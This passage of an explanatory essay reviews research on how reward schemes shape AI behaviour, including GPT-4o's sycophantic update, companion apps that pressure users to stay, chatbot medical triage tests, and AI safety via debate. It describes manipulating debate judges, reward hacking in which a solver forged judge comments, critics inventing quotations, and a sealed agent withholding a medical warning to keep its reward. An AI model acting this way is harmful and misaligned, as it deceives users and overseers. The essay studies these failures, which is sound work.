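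Ratings from real users can teach a model to end conversations. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn "love" reactions, which people tend to leave as they finish a conversation. It reports that the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes answered gibberish with a goodbye. This termination bias, the reverse of what Dai predicted for BoMAI, arose because the reward happened to come at the end.

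### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and three days later it began withdrawing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update unintentionally made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed memory and how the model used recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings "likely" amplified the shift. It did not report results for a version trained without the ratings, so its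 account of how much they contributed is its own judgment.

The checks before release had a related weakness, because they relied on much the same human judgement as the training, and people who enjoy flattery will approve of it in both. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between replies and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test aimed at flattery and chose to go by the users.

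In its first explanation, quoted on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This is the judge error from the cancer example. Neither account suggests that the update rewarded longer conversations.

### Rewarding a longer conversation

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a test by Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters. The researchers trained a reward model on signs of engagement collected automatically from users' conversations. The chatbot then produced several candidate replies, and the system rejected those that the reward model scored low. In trials on groups of 10,000 new daily users, conversations became up to 70% longer and over 30% more users came back.

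OpenAI describes its own aim differently. "Our goal isn't to hold your attention", it wrote in August 2025 in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. The company says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. If a model were rewarded for return visits, sending someone to hospital would reduce its reward only a little, because a patient who recovers can come back. Flattery could still increase the reward, since people may also return to a chatbot that flatters them. But OpenAI is describing how it judges its product, and doesn't explain how it calculates rewards in training.

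### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support from an AI character, and most of them earn more from users who stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. For each app, GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations and said goodbye after four exchanges. Two of the researchers then classified each reply.

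Of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps, 374 used emotional pressure to hold the user. The most common kind suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others said that the character would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding them back. The rates varied widely:

| App | Replies that tried to hold the user |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
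| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Flourish is a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium extras at the time. De Freitas and colleagues had predicted that it would be different. The other five apps' rates don't match their business models as closely. Chai carried advertisements and came from the company that had published a method for lengthening conversations, yet its rate was less than half that of Replika, which carried no advertisements. The audit doesn't show whether the replies came from training for engagement, from a developer's instructions or from characters imitating clingy people in fiction.

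To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot sent either a polite reply or one of five messages modelled on those from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

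| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or polite | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| The character would suffer | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Physical restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| "One more thing" to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |

The headline claim that engagement rose by up to 14 times is roughly right for the number of messages, but time spent rose about sixfold at most, to just over a minute and a half. Much of this engagement was also unwilling. Among 250 participants who sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were simply being polite.

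The promise of one more thing to say was the most effective reply, and it did not make people more inclined to quit. It worked by making them curious rather than by making the conversation more enjoyable. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked equally well after five or fifteen minutes of conversation. Selecting a system for engagement would therefore tend to favor this trick over the cruder ones, and users would have less reason to complain.

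These results show that chatbots can delay a departure, which is half of what Dai described, but the user in each case had already decided to leave. BoMAI would act earlier, by withholding the fact that would make the operator want to leave. In the researchers' samples from three other sets of chatbot conversations, only 12–23% of conversations contained a goodbye, so a system that responded only to goodbyes would miss most departures. The study also didn't involve advice, and a message like "I want to say one more thing" isn't a false answer to a question.

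### Symptoms put to a chatbot

Many people ask chatbots a version of the question in Dai's example. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

The most widely discussed test was of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 60 short descriptions of patients and varied details such as race, sex and access to care, which gave 960 responses. Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set the correct level of urgency for each case. The chatbot had to choose one of four options, from monitoring the problem at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

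The chatbot underrated the urgency in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), each time advising a visit to a doctor within 24–48 hours. These emergencies covered only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The chatbot also overrated the urgency in 83 of 128 responses to cases that needed only home care (65%), though it sent none of these patients to the emergency department. In a supplementary test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, it did not underrate the urgency in any of 128 responses.

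Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six other models. With the original prompt, the models underrated the emergencies 17% of the time. When the cases were in a patient's words and the models could answer freely, the figure was 50%. When the models had to answer the same messages with a single letter, it was 21%. All the free-text "misses" were placed at the level for seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours on the four-level scale, though the replies themselves usually told the patient to be seen that day. A physician who checked the results didn't think the asthma case had to count as an emergency.

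Other recent tests used different cases and chatbots. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Nour and Weilnhammer, 2026) used 112 psychiatric cases with urgency levels fixed in advance, and also compared the chatbots' answers with clinicians' ratings. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on respiratory questions, also with reference levels fixed in advance. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the British health service's online symptom checker.

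| Chatbots and cases | Emergencies or high-risk cases underrated | Errors in the other direction |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, general medicine | 52% | 65% of home-care cases |
| 15 chatbots, psychiatry | 5.5% | 763 of 786 errors at all levels |
| ChatGPT-5.5, respiratory | 8% | 5.3% of all responses |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, respiratory | 16% | 6.7% of all responses |
| Grok 4.1, respiratory | 22% | 7.3% of all responses |
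| ChatGPT and Gemini, self-triage | none of 5 cases | one non-emergency case, by both |

The rows cover different cases and define errors differently, so they aren't a ranking. "Too urgent" can mean recommending a routine appointment for someone who could have stayed at home. The psychiatric estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8% to 15.9%.

### People and chatbots together

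A correct answer helps only if the person describes the problem well enough to get it and then follows it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use at home. Each participant read a medical scenario and chose what to do, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right choice for each of the ten scenarios.

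Given the full scenario, the models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time on average. People who used the models chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the user's first message left out important information. In 7 of those, the user supplied more later. Some users received a relevant suggestion and didn't use it. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

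### Ignorance, caution or a reward for talking

A missed emergency can therefore come from missing information, poor medical judgment or a disagreement about what counts as an emergency. ChatGPT Health sometimes named the warning sign in an asthma attack and then explained it away. Reassurance from friends or family also shifted its advice in borderline cases, mostly within the range that physicians considered acceptable. A pleasant manner may also do harm, since *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training models for warmth made wrong answers more likely, especially when the user had stated a belief. All of these problems can occur without a reward for keeping the person in conversation.

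The errors also don't run consistently in the direction that such a reward would favour. An agent rewarded for avoiding an early exit would tend to underrate emergencies, but 97% of the errors in the psychiatric test overrated urgency. Ordinary caution could explain this. The symptoms example also predicts it for a single answer when users reward an alarming "yes" more than a reassuring "no", so the direction of the errors can't show what caused them.

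In the tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, about 37% of the models' free-text answers included a question, and 60% made the advice depend on something the patient could check or report. In the diabetes case, the answers included a request for a glucose reading, but they also named the apparent problem and advised the patient to be seen that day. BoMAI, by contrast, would withhold the warning until the last step.

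Most of these tests scored a single reply, so they couldn't show whether a longer conversation made the advice less true. Bean and colleagues allowed longer conversations, and their 30 transcripts gave mixed evidence. Some people added symptoms needed for a correct answer, but in two cases the model first answered correctly and then added wrong answers after the person gave more details. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attributed this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence that training over more steps is safe.

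None of these experiments rewarded a model for continued conversation and then measured the truth of its medical advice. An experiment could do this by training two copies of a model, rewarding only one of them for each further exchange, and giving both the same patients. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend scripting the patients' answers in advance, which would let each copy ask questions without relying on a simulated patient. The experiment would need to record when each copy first told a patient to go to hospital, because otherwise a delayed warning would count as a correct answer.

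## Two agents arguing before one judge

Debate is a training method in which two AI systems argue about a question in front of a person, who picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* for questions too hard for a person to judge alone. In the cancer example, a second agent as capable as BoMAI would earn its reward by finding the flaw in BoMAI's proposal, so the researcher would not have to find it alone.

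### The rules and the assumption behind them

Both agents see the question and state an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who wins. One agent's gain is always the other's loss, so a win can count as 1 and a defeat as 0. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to pick the agent that said the most useful true thing.

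Nobody assigns the agents a side, so neither has to defend a false answer. After training, the agent can answer questions without a debate and, if training worked, will give answers it could successfully defend in one.

The method assumes that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, an agent that lies gives its opponent an easy win, and both agents do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the assumption holds in a particular setting.

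The assumption is about how much criticism lowers a proposal's chance of being accepted. In the earlier example, the researcher accepted a false proposal 80% of the time and a true one 70% of the time, so the agent presented the false one. Suppose an opponent's best criticism lowers these figures to 30% and 60%. The agent now does better with the true proposal, although the researcher knows no more about cancer than before. But if the criticism lowered the false proposal's figure only to 65%, and the true one's to 60%, the agent would still present the false one.

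### One line of argument instead of a whole tree

Operators who asked BoMAI to criticise its own answers would have to search the tree of arguments themselves, whereas in a debate the agents search it. Each agent considers the possible replies privately and shows the judge only the one it expects to be decisive. In the earlier example with six levels of objections, a single debate covers seven of the 1,093 claims.

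Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge never hears about the beaches in Bali or the temperature in Alaska, because neither agent expects these to decide the debate. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, since that would concede that Bob had found a better answer than Alaska.

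This works only if both agents are good at choosing arguments. An amateur can learn which of two professional Go players is stronger by watching them play one game, but can learn little about the best opening move from a game between two beginners. Similarly, a false proposal that survives a weak critic may still have an obvious flaw.

Another of their examples is counting the prime numbers below one million, of which there are 78,498. The judge can check whether a single number is prime but has no time to count them all. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499. She must also state how many are in each half of the range, where the true figures are 41,538 and 36,960. Because her total is wrong, at least one of these two figures is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until one number is left, which takes about 20 rounds. The judge only has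 to add up pairs of figures and check one number, and Alice can win only by giving the right total at the start.

Irving and colleagues state this as a theorem. Their judge works in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With a single agent, such a judge can settle problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to check. With two perfect debaters and enough rounds, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

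Irving and colleagues describe the theorem as an analogy, since real agents aren't perfect and real judges make mistakes. The theorem also assumes that the judge can check the last claim in the debate. An argument about a stroke might depend on whether the operator can raise both arms, which they can test on the spot, but one about a new cancer drug might depend on an experiment nobody has done. They compare debating a claim that can't be checked to debating how a coin landed when nobody ever reveals it.

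### Putting the debate in the sealed room

In the 2019 discussion, Cohen suggested placing two cloned agents in BoMAI's room and giving one a reward of *r* and the other 1 − *r*. Dai replied that the agents would apparently have to simulate each other, which is impossible. To predict its reward, BoMAI would have to run its clone's calculations, which include a prediction of BoMAI, and so on without end. Cohen agreed and withdrew the idea.

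He then offered what he called an unpolished alternative, based on minimax, the standard way to plan in games such as chess. Each agent would treat the room as responding to two texts, its own and its opponent's. It would choose the text that gives it the highest reward if the opponent makes the most damaging reply. In the cancer example, it would compare 0.6 for the true proposal with 0.3 for the false one, without needing to simulate another agent. Dai thought this should work, since it amounts to one AI playing both sides. He added that nobody could easily predict how superintelligent players would play such a game with a human judge.

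He also asked whether debate was "benign" in Cohen's sense, meaning that the agents would have no goals outside the room. Cohen said it was not, because either debater would gain if the operator left and built another AI that took over the world, replaced the judge and declared that debater the winner. Dai suggested a box with a door that ends the episode when it opens. Cohen answered that also adding the human mentor and the amnesia chamber from his draft would more or less reinvent BoMAI. He said debate without the chamber might still be benign, but he didn't know how to prove it. He thought the judge could also favour the safer side from the start in a decision such as whether to release an AI.

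### "Stop reading my opponent"

Dai also pointed out that an agent about to lose could tell the judge that its opponent is attacking the judge's mind, and that the judge will lose control of themselves if they keep reading the opponent's messages. The judge could ask the accuser to explain, but the explanation might itself be an attempt at manipulation. Asking the accused agent to reply would mean taking the risk the accuser warned about.

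Cohen proposed that if agent A ever suggests that the judge should stop reading agent B, the judge does so and picks the winner at random, with a 25% chance for A. An agent that expects to win an ordinary debate would then reduce its chance of winning by making the suggestion. Dai replied that B would have a 75% chance of winning even when it really was attacking the judge, compared with 50% for arguing honestly in an evenly matched debate. He expected the agents to race to manipulate the judge first, or one of them to attack, get blocked and be left with a 75% chance of winning.

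The 25% figure also fails to stop all false accusations. An agent with a 5% chance of winning would raise it to 25% by accusing its opponent. Changing the figure doesn't solve the problem, as the next table shows for an attack that would succeed 90% of the time if nobody interrupted it:

| Accuser's chance of winning | A false accusation pays if the accuser's chance was below | Attacker's chance of winning |
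|---|---|---|
| 0% | (never pays) | 90% |
| 25% | 25% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 25% |

For an attack to be no better than arguing honestly against an equal, the accuser must have at least a 50% chance of winning. But then every agent that falls behind has a reason to make an accusation. No fixed chance can deter both attacks and false accusations, because it is the same whether the accusation is true or false.

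Cohen explained that he had meant the rule only as an answer to false accusations. For real attacks, he relied on the assumption behind debate that exposing manipulation is easier than carrying it out. If that is true, the judge can keep reading both agents and insist that A explain what B is doing. If A convinces the judge, B loses.

Dai thought this assumption ruled out a large class of possible weaknesses in a judge. He compared them with a bug in a computer's network software that lets an attacker take control by sending the right data. A warning doesn't help if the computer keeps receiving the data. He couldn't find an argument for the assumption in *AI safety via debate*, and Cohen had little to add.

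Irving and colleagues discuss attacks on the judge. They doubt that one short sentence could take over a person's mind, so they recommend keeping statements short enough that an attack would need many of them, which would give the opponent time to point it out. This is a reasonable precaution against gradual persuasion, but it would not protect the judge if a very capable agent found a short message that works.

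### The symptoms question with two agents

Neither Irving and colleagues nor the participants in the 2019 discussion applied debate to Dai's symptoms question. The argument here is an inference from their rules, and its figures are illustrative.

Suppose the operator puts two evenly matched agents in BoMAI's room and keeps its system of rewards. At each step both agents put up a text, and the operator divides one point between them. If the operator leaves early, both agents get 0 for every remaining step. The operator needs emergency treatment and would recognise a true warning, give the whole point to the agent who gave it, and leave. With ten steps left, the agents can expect:

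- both keep quiet: 10 × 0.5 = 5 each
- one says "go to hospital": 1 for that agent and 0 for the other

Both agents gain by staying silent about what the other has left out. Normally an agent would benefit from exposing an omission, since its opponent's loss is its own gain, but here the exposure also cuts the total points from 10 to 1. Irving and colleagues warn against payoffs that let both agents gain together. They considered rewarding both agents for appearing honest, but feared that the two would collude on statements that sounded consistent and were all lies.

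At the last step, an agent loses nothing by giving a warning, so both agents would give it then and share the point, and each would still have 5 in total. An agent that gives the warning earlier, with *k* steps left, gets 1 point instead of *k*/2, so it loses points if more than two steps remain. The operator therefore learns about the emergency at the tenth step, just as with a single agent that keeps asking questions.

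This silence lasts only while each agent trusts the other to stay quiet. If the agents take turns speaking, one of them has no turn at the last step and would get nothing for that step. That agent does better by giving the warning one step earlier, which earns it 1 instead of 0.5. Its opponent can foresee this and give the warning a step before that, and the same reasoning leads back to the first step. Cohen's minimax agents would also warn the operator immediately, because each would assume that the other was about to. But agents that learn from past episodes might discover that their opponents usually keep quiet.

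A single verdict for the whole debate, as in the original rules, removes the agents' reason to stay silent. If the operator gives the verdict on leaving, the agents share one point no matter when the episode ends. An agent that keeps quiet expects 0.5, and one that gives the warning gets 1. Its opponent could give the warning first, so it also has a reason to hurry, unlike a single agent scored once for the whole conversation.

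A frightened operator might leave without giving a verdict, in which case the computer could divide the point equally. If this happened 30% of the time, the warning would be worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, which is still more than 0.5. Equal division would also fix the step-by-step version. If each agent got 0.5 for every step lost to an early exit, an immediate warning would be worth 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, compared with 5 for silence.

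None of this corrects the operator's mistakes. Suppose a healthy but anxious operator asks the same question, and would side with a false alarm 60% of the time even after hearing the best case against it. An agent that denies the emergency then wins 40% of the time against an opponent that raises the alarm, but it would win 50% of the time if it raised the alarm too. Both agents therefore tell the operator to go to hospital.

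### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Real agents also have limited computing power, which a dishonest agent can exploit. It can divide an easy question into claims so difficult that its opponent can't find the false one, even when both agents know that one of the claims must be false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that this problem, known as the obfuscated arguments problem, arose spontaneously in earlier experiments on debate.

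*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), an earlier theoretical paper, avoids the problem by making the agents write out the entire argument. One agent receives *p*, the probability that the judge accepts its case, and the other receives 1 − *p*. The agent defending the correct answer can always expect to receive more than its opponent, even with limited computing time. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider writing out the full argument a significant sacrifice, since part of debate's appeal was that the agents could go straight to the point in dispute.

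In their own protocol, the prover, Alice, breaks her argument into smaller claims, and the estimator, Bob, gives each claim a probability. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, says which, and the two debate that claim in the same way.

For example, suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with 100 claims, all of which must be true for the conclusion to follow. Exactly one is false, and neither agent knows which. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have to guess which one, with a 1 in 100 chance of being right. In the new protocol, he can give every claim a probability of 99%, and Alice can't reliably find a mistake in his numbers. Bob can still reject the conclusion without finding the flaw, because each claim can be 99% likely even when the conclusion is certainly false.

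The protocol also rejects some true conclusions, such as a correct cancer proposal that depends on a long and delicate chain of reasoning. If Bob had given each claim a 99.9% probability, the conclusion would have been at least 90% likely, so a difference of less than one percentage point per claim can decide the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable if small changes like this don't matter much. They prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win, and that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power.

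A corrected version of the proof appeared in July 2026 because an earlier one had defined stability wrongly. The result also assumes that human judgment gives correct answers to simple questions, so it doesn't show how good that judgment is.

### Human judges

In the first experiment, the judge was a program that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognise handwritten digits from only a few pixels. Two agents who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest agent counted as the winner only if it beat the liar's best choice among the nine wrong digits.

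| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest agent wins, liar must commit to a digit | Honest agent wins, liar may change its claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Making the lying agent commit to one answer helped a great deal. But neither agent could lie about the colour of a pixel, so the experiment tested whether an agent could mislead the judge by choosing which pixels to show, not by making false statements.

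Later experiments used written arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes two influential results from 2024. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see. Debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters helped them more. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues) included questions where the debaters had no hidden text, and on those, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly. The cancer researcher's situation is closer to those questions, because BoMAI's advantage would be its reasoning, not a document it could quote.

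Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no secret text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read the debate and chose again. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the general subject. The five experiments with people had 507 participants in total.

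Participants who read a debate improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). Those who questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, went from 51.3% to 48.8%. About half of the debate group's gain could have come from confusion, since people confused into choosing at random would have gone from 41.3% to about 50%. The single-adviser group started at 51.3%, so confusion couldn't have raised its score.

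Combining several people's verdicts gave better results. When Carro and colleagues weighted participants' votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting participants discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement. In the sealed room, this would mean replacing the single operator with a small group that votes.

### Tricks that shift the verdict

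Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether an agent could win votes by style. Two language models argued about a detective story, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to be long-winded, use unnecessary jargon, contain logical fallacies or repeatedly emphasize an early claim. Each of 369 participants read one debate, but not the story, and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

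The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The experiment was too small to show which trick worked best. Only 30% of participants could say which side had used a trick, and they were less likely to vote for that side.

Two details of the design make this weaker evidence against debate. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none of them the other way, so the result doesn't show how well an average trick works. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out the jargon or the fallacy, though a trained debater would have reason to. The experiment shows that people are vulnerable to such tricks, but it doesn't test whether an opponent could protect them.

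Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. There were only four stories, and the order never changed within a story, so the gap might mean that speaking order matters more than any of the tricks, or that two of the mysteries were harder than the others.

### When the judge is a language model

Developers would probably use a language model to judge most debates in training, and the results with such judges are less encouraging. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be due to chance (*p* = 0.068). The accuracy of Gemma 3, a small model with 4 billion parameters, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing.

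*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also includes a case where debate made no clear difference. A 20-billion-parameter model judged programming answers debated by a related 120-billion-parameter model. On a scale from 0 to 1, a full debate raised the judge's score by 0.014 with one set of instructions and lowered it by 0.016 with another, and neither change was statistically significant. Carro and colleagues summarise the paper's wider finding as showing that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

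The models in these experiments had not been trained to win those debates. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained theirs to win in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which makes their experiment the closest to BoMAI's situation. One agent solved a difficult mathematics problem, and a critic then argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, which did not change during training, voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver received the share of votes in its favour, *r*, and the critic received 1 − *r*, the same split that Cohen had withdrawn in 2019. A single language model learned both roles by trial and error, so neither agent had to simulate the other.

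For comparison, the researchers also trained a solver without a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic into its solutions, and about 90% of solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Dai predicted this pattern for BoMAI, and the researchers could measure it here because the problems had known answers.

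With a critic, the solver did not develop these habits, and its accuracy stayed close to its peak for much longer. The peak itself was only slightly higher:

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the correct answer | 77.3% |

This more stable accuracy matters most for questions like the cancer researcher's, where nobody knows the right answer or can tell when to stop training. In some runs, Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overcame this instruction, with or without a critic, because correct answers received more reward.

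In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead agents to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless designers restrict them. They stopped the criticisms from growing by limiting them to between 50 and 150 words, but this also left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Even with the limit, a critic facing a deliberately weakened judge invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable again, although both agents then resorted to bold type and capital letters.

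Another test bears directly on the claim that a lie is easier to expose than to defend. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train a critic in two ways. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when it was rewarded for doing so. It improved only slowly when it was rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

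## Scoring answers after the facts are known

In a debate, the judge still gives the verdict before anyone has acted on the answer. If the score came later, a false answer could no longer get full marks just by sounding right.

### Ratings before and after the purchase

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of shopping assistant. One learned from ratings customers gave straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings they gave after finding out what they had bought. A language model simulated both the customers and the outcomes, which is why the method is called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Only the assistant could see the products' features, as in the simulated shop of *Machine Bullshit*, a later paper with the same two lead authors.

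Each customer needed a product with a certain feature, such as a TV with 8K resolution, and could buy one of three products or nothing. A large model, Llama-3.1-70B, played a customer who visited two stores, talked to each store's assistant, made a choice and said which service was better. The assistants, Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, learned from 10,000 of these comparisons. In the main hindsight version, before comparing the stores, the customer learned whether their purchase had the required feature but nothing about the other products.

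Liang and colleagues also calculated how well each customer had really done:

- no purchase: 0
- a product without the required feature: −1
- a product with the feature: the lowest price of any suitable product, divided by the price paid

If two suitable TVs cost $1,438 and $1,860, a customer who buys the dearer one therefore scores 0.77. The table gives the averages for one of the Llama-2 assistants, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1:

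| When the simulated customer gave the rating | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own, smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

No customer can score below −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed. They would have been better off leaving the shop without buying anything, but they were almost perfectly satisfied.

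Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each use one of two Llama-3 assistants, whose replies were prepared in advance. After rating the service, buyers learned whether the product had the feature. Participants then rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
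| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the more honest assistant.

Hindsight helps because an early rating depends on what the customer expects, and the assistant can change those expectations by what it says. Its words can't make the simulator show a feature that the product lacks. Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even if the simulator makes mistakes, since the assistant's words don't cause them. The mistakes can still reward bad advice. If a simulator wrongly showed a toxic drug to be harmless, an assistant would learn to recommend it.

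An evaluator scoring in hindsight also needs to know the relevant facts. In one failure, two dishwashers had the adjustable racks the customer wanted, one for $950 and one for $770. The assistant mentioned only the more expensive one, which the customer bought. The customer then saw that it had the racks, but never learned about the cheaper one. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight may still encourage an assistant to conceal prices.

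A simulation must run for long enough, too. Liang and colleagues prove that if each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and one step's reward can vary by at most 1, then stopping *N* steps after the advice changes a comparison between two answers by at most:

γᴺ⁺¹/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9, this is about 1.09 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The main result of a purchase appears at once, but the result of a cancer treatment may take years. Liang and colleagues say that complex outcomes with many stages will need more elaborate simulations.

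A simulation could run in the sealed room before the operator types the reward, so the reward would still come before the door opens. But a simulator that reliably showed whether a cancer treatment works would already have answered the researcher's question. Likewise, a sick operator who saw a simulation of themselves collapsing an hour later wouldn't need BoMAI to tell them to go to hospital.

Simulated hindsight is more useful for training on cases where the facts are already available, in the hope that honesty carries over to new cases. There is some evidence that it does. After training only in the shop, the hindsight assistant averaged 0.50 on a set of tests for invented facts, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings. BoMAI wouldn't carry over such a habit, because it works out the most rewarding plan from scratch in each episode. It would be honest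 only when it expected the operator to see the outcome.

### What a real delay would cost

Waiting for the real outcome avoids the need for a simulator. A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* complained that a sealed oracle, an AI built only to answer questions, can give bad advice and "can't be punished for that". Setting the reward after the door opens would allow punishment, but it would also give BoMAI an incentive to influence events outside. BoMAI lacks that incentive only because its rewards are complete before the door opens.

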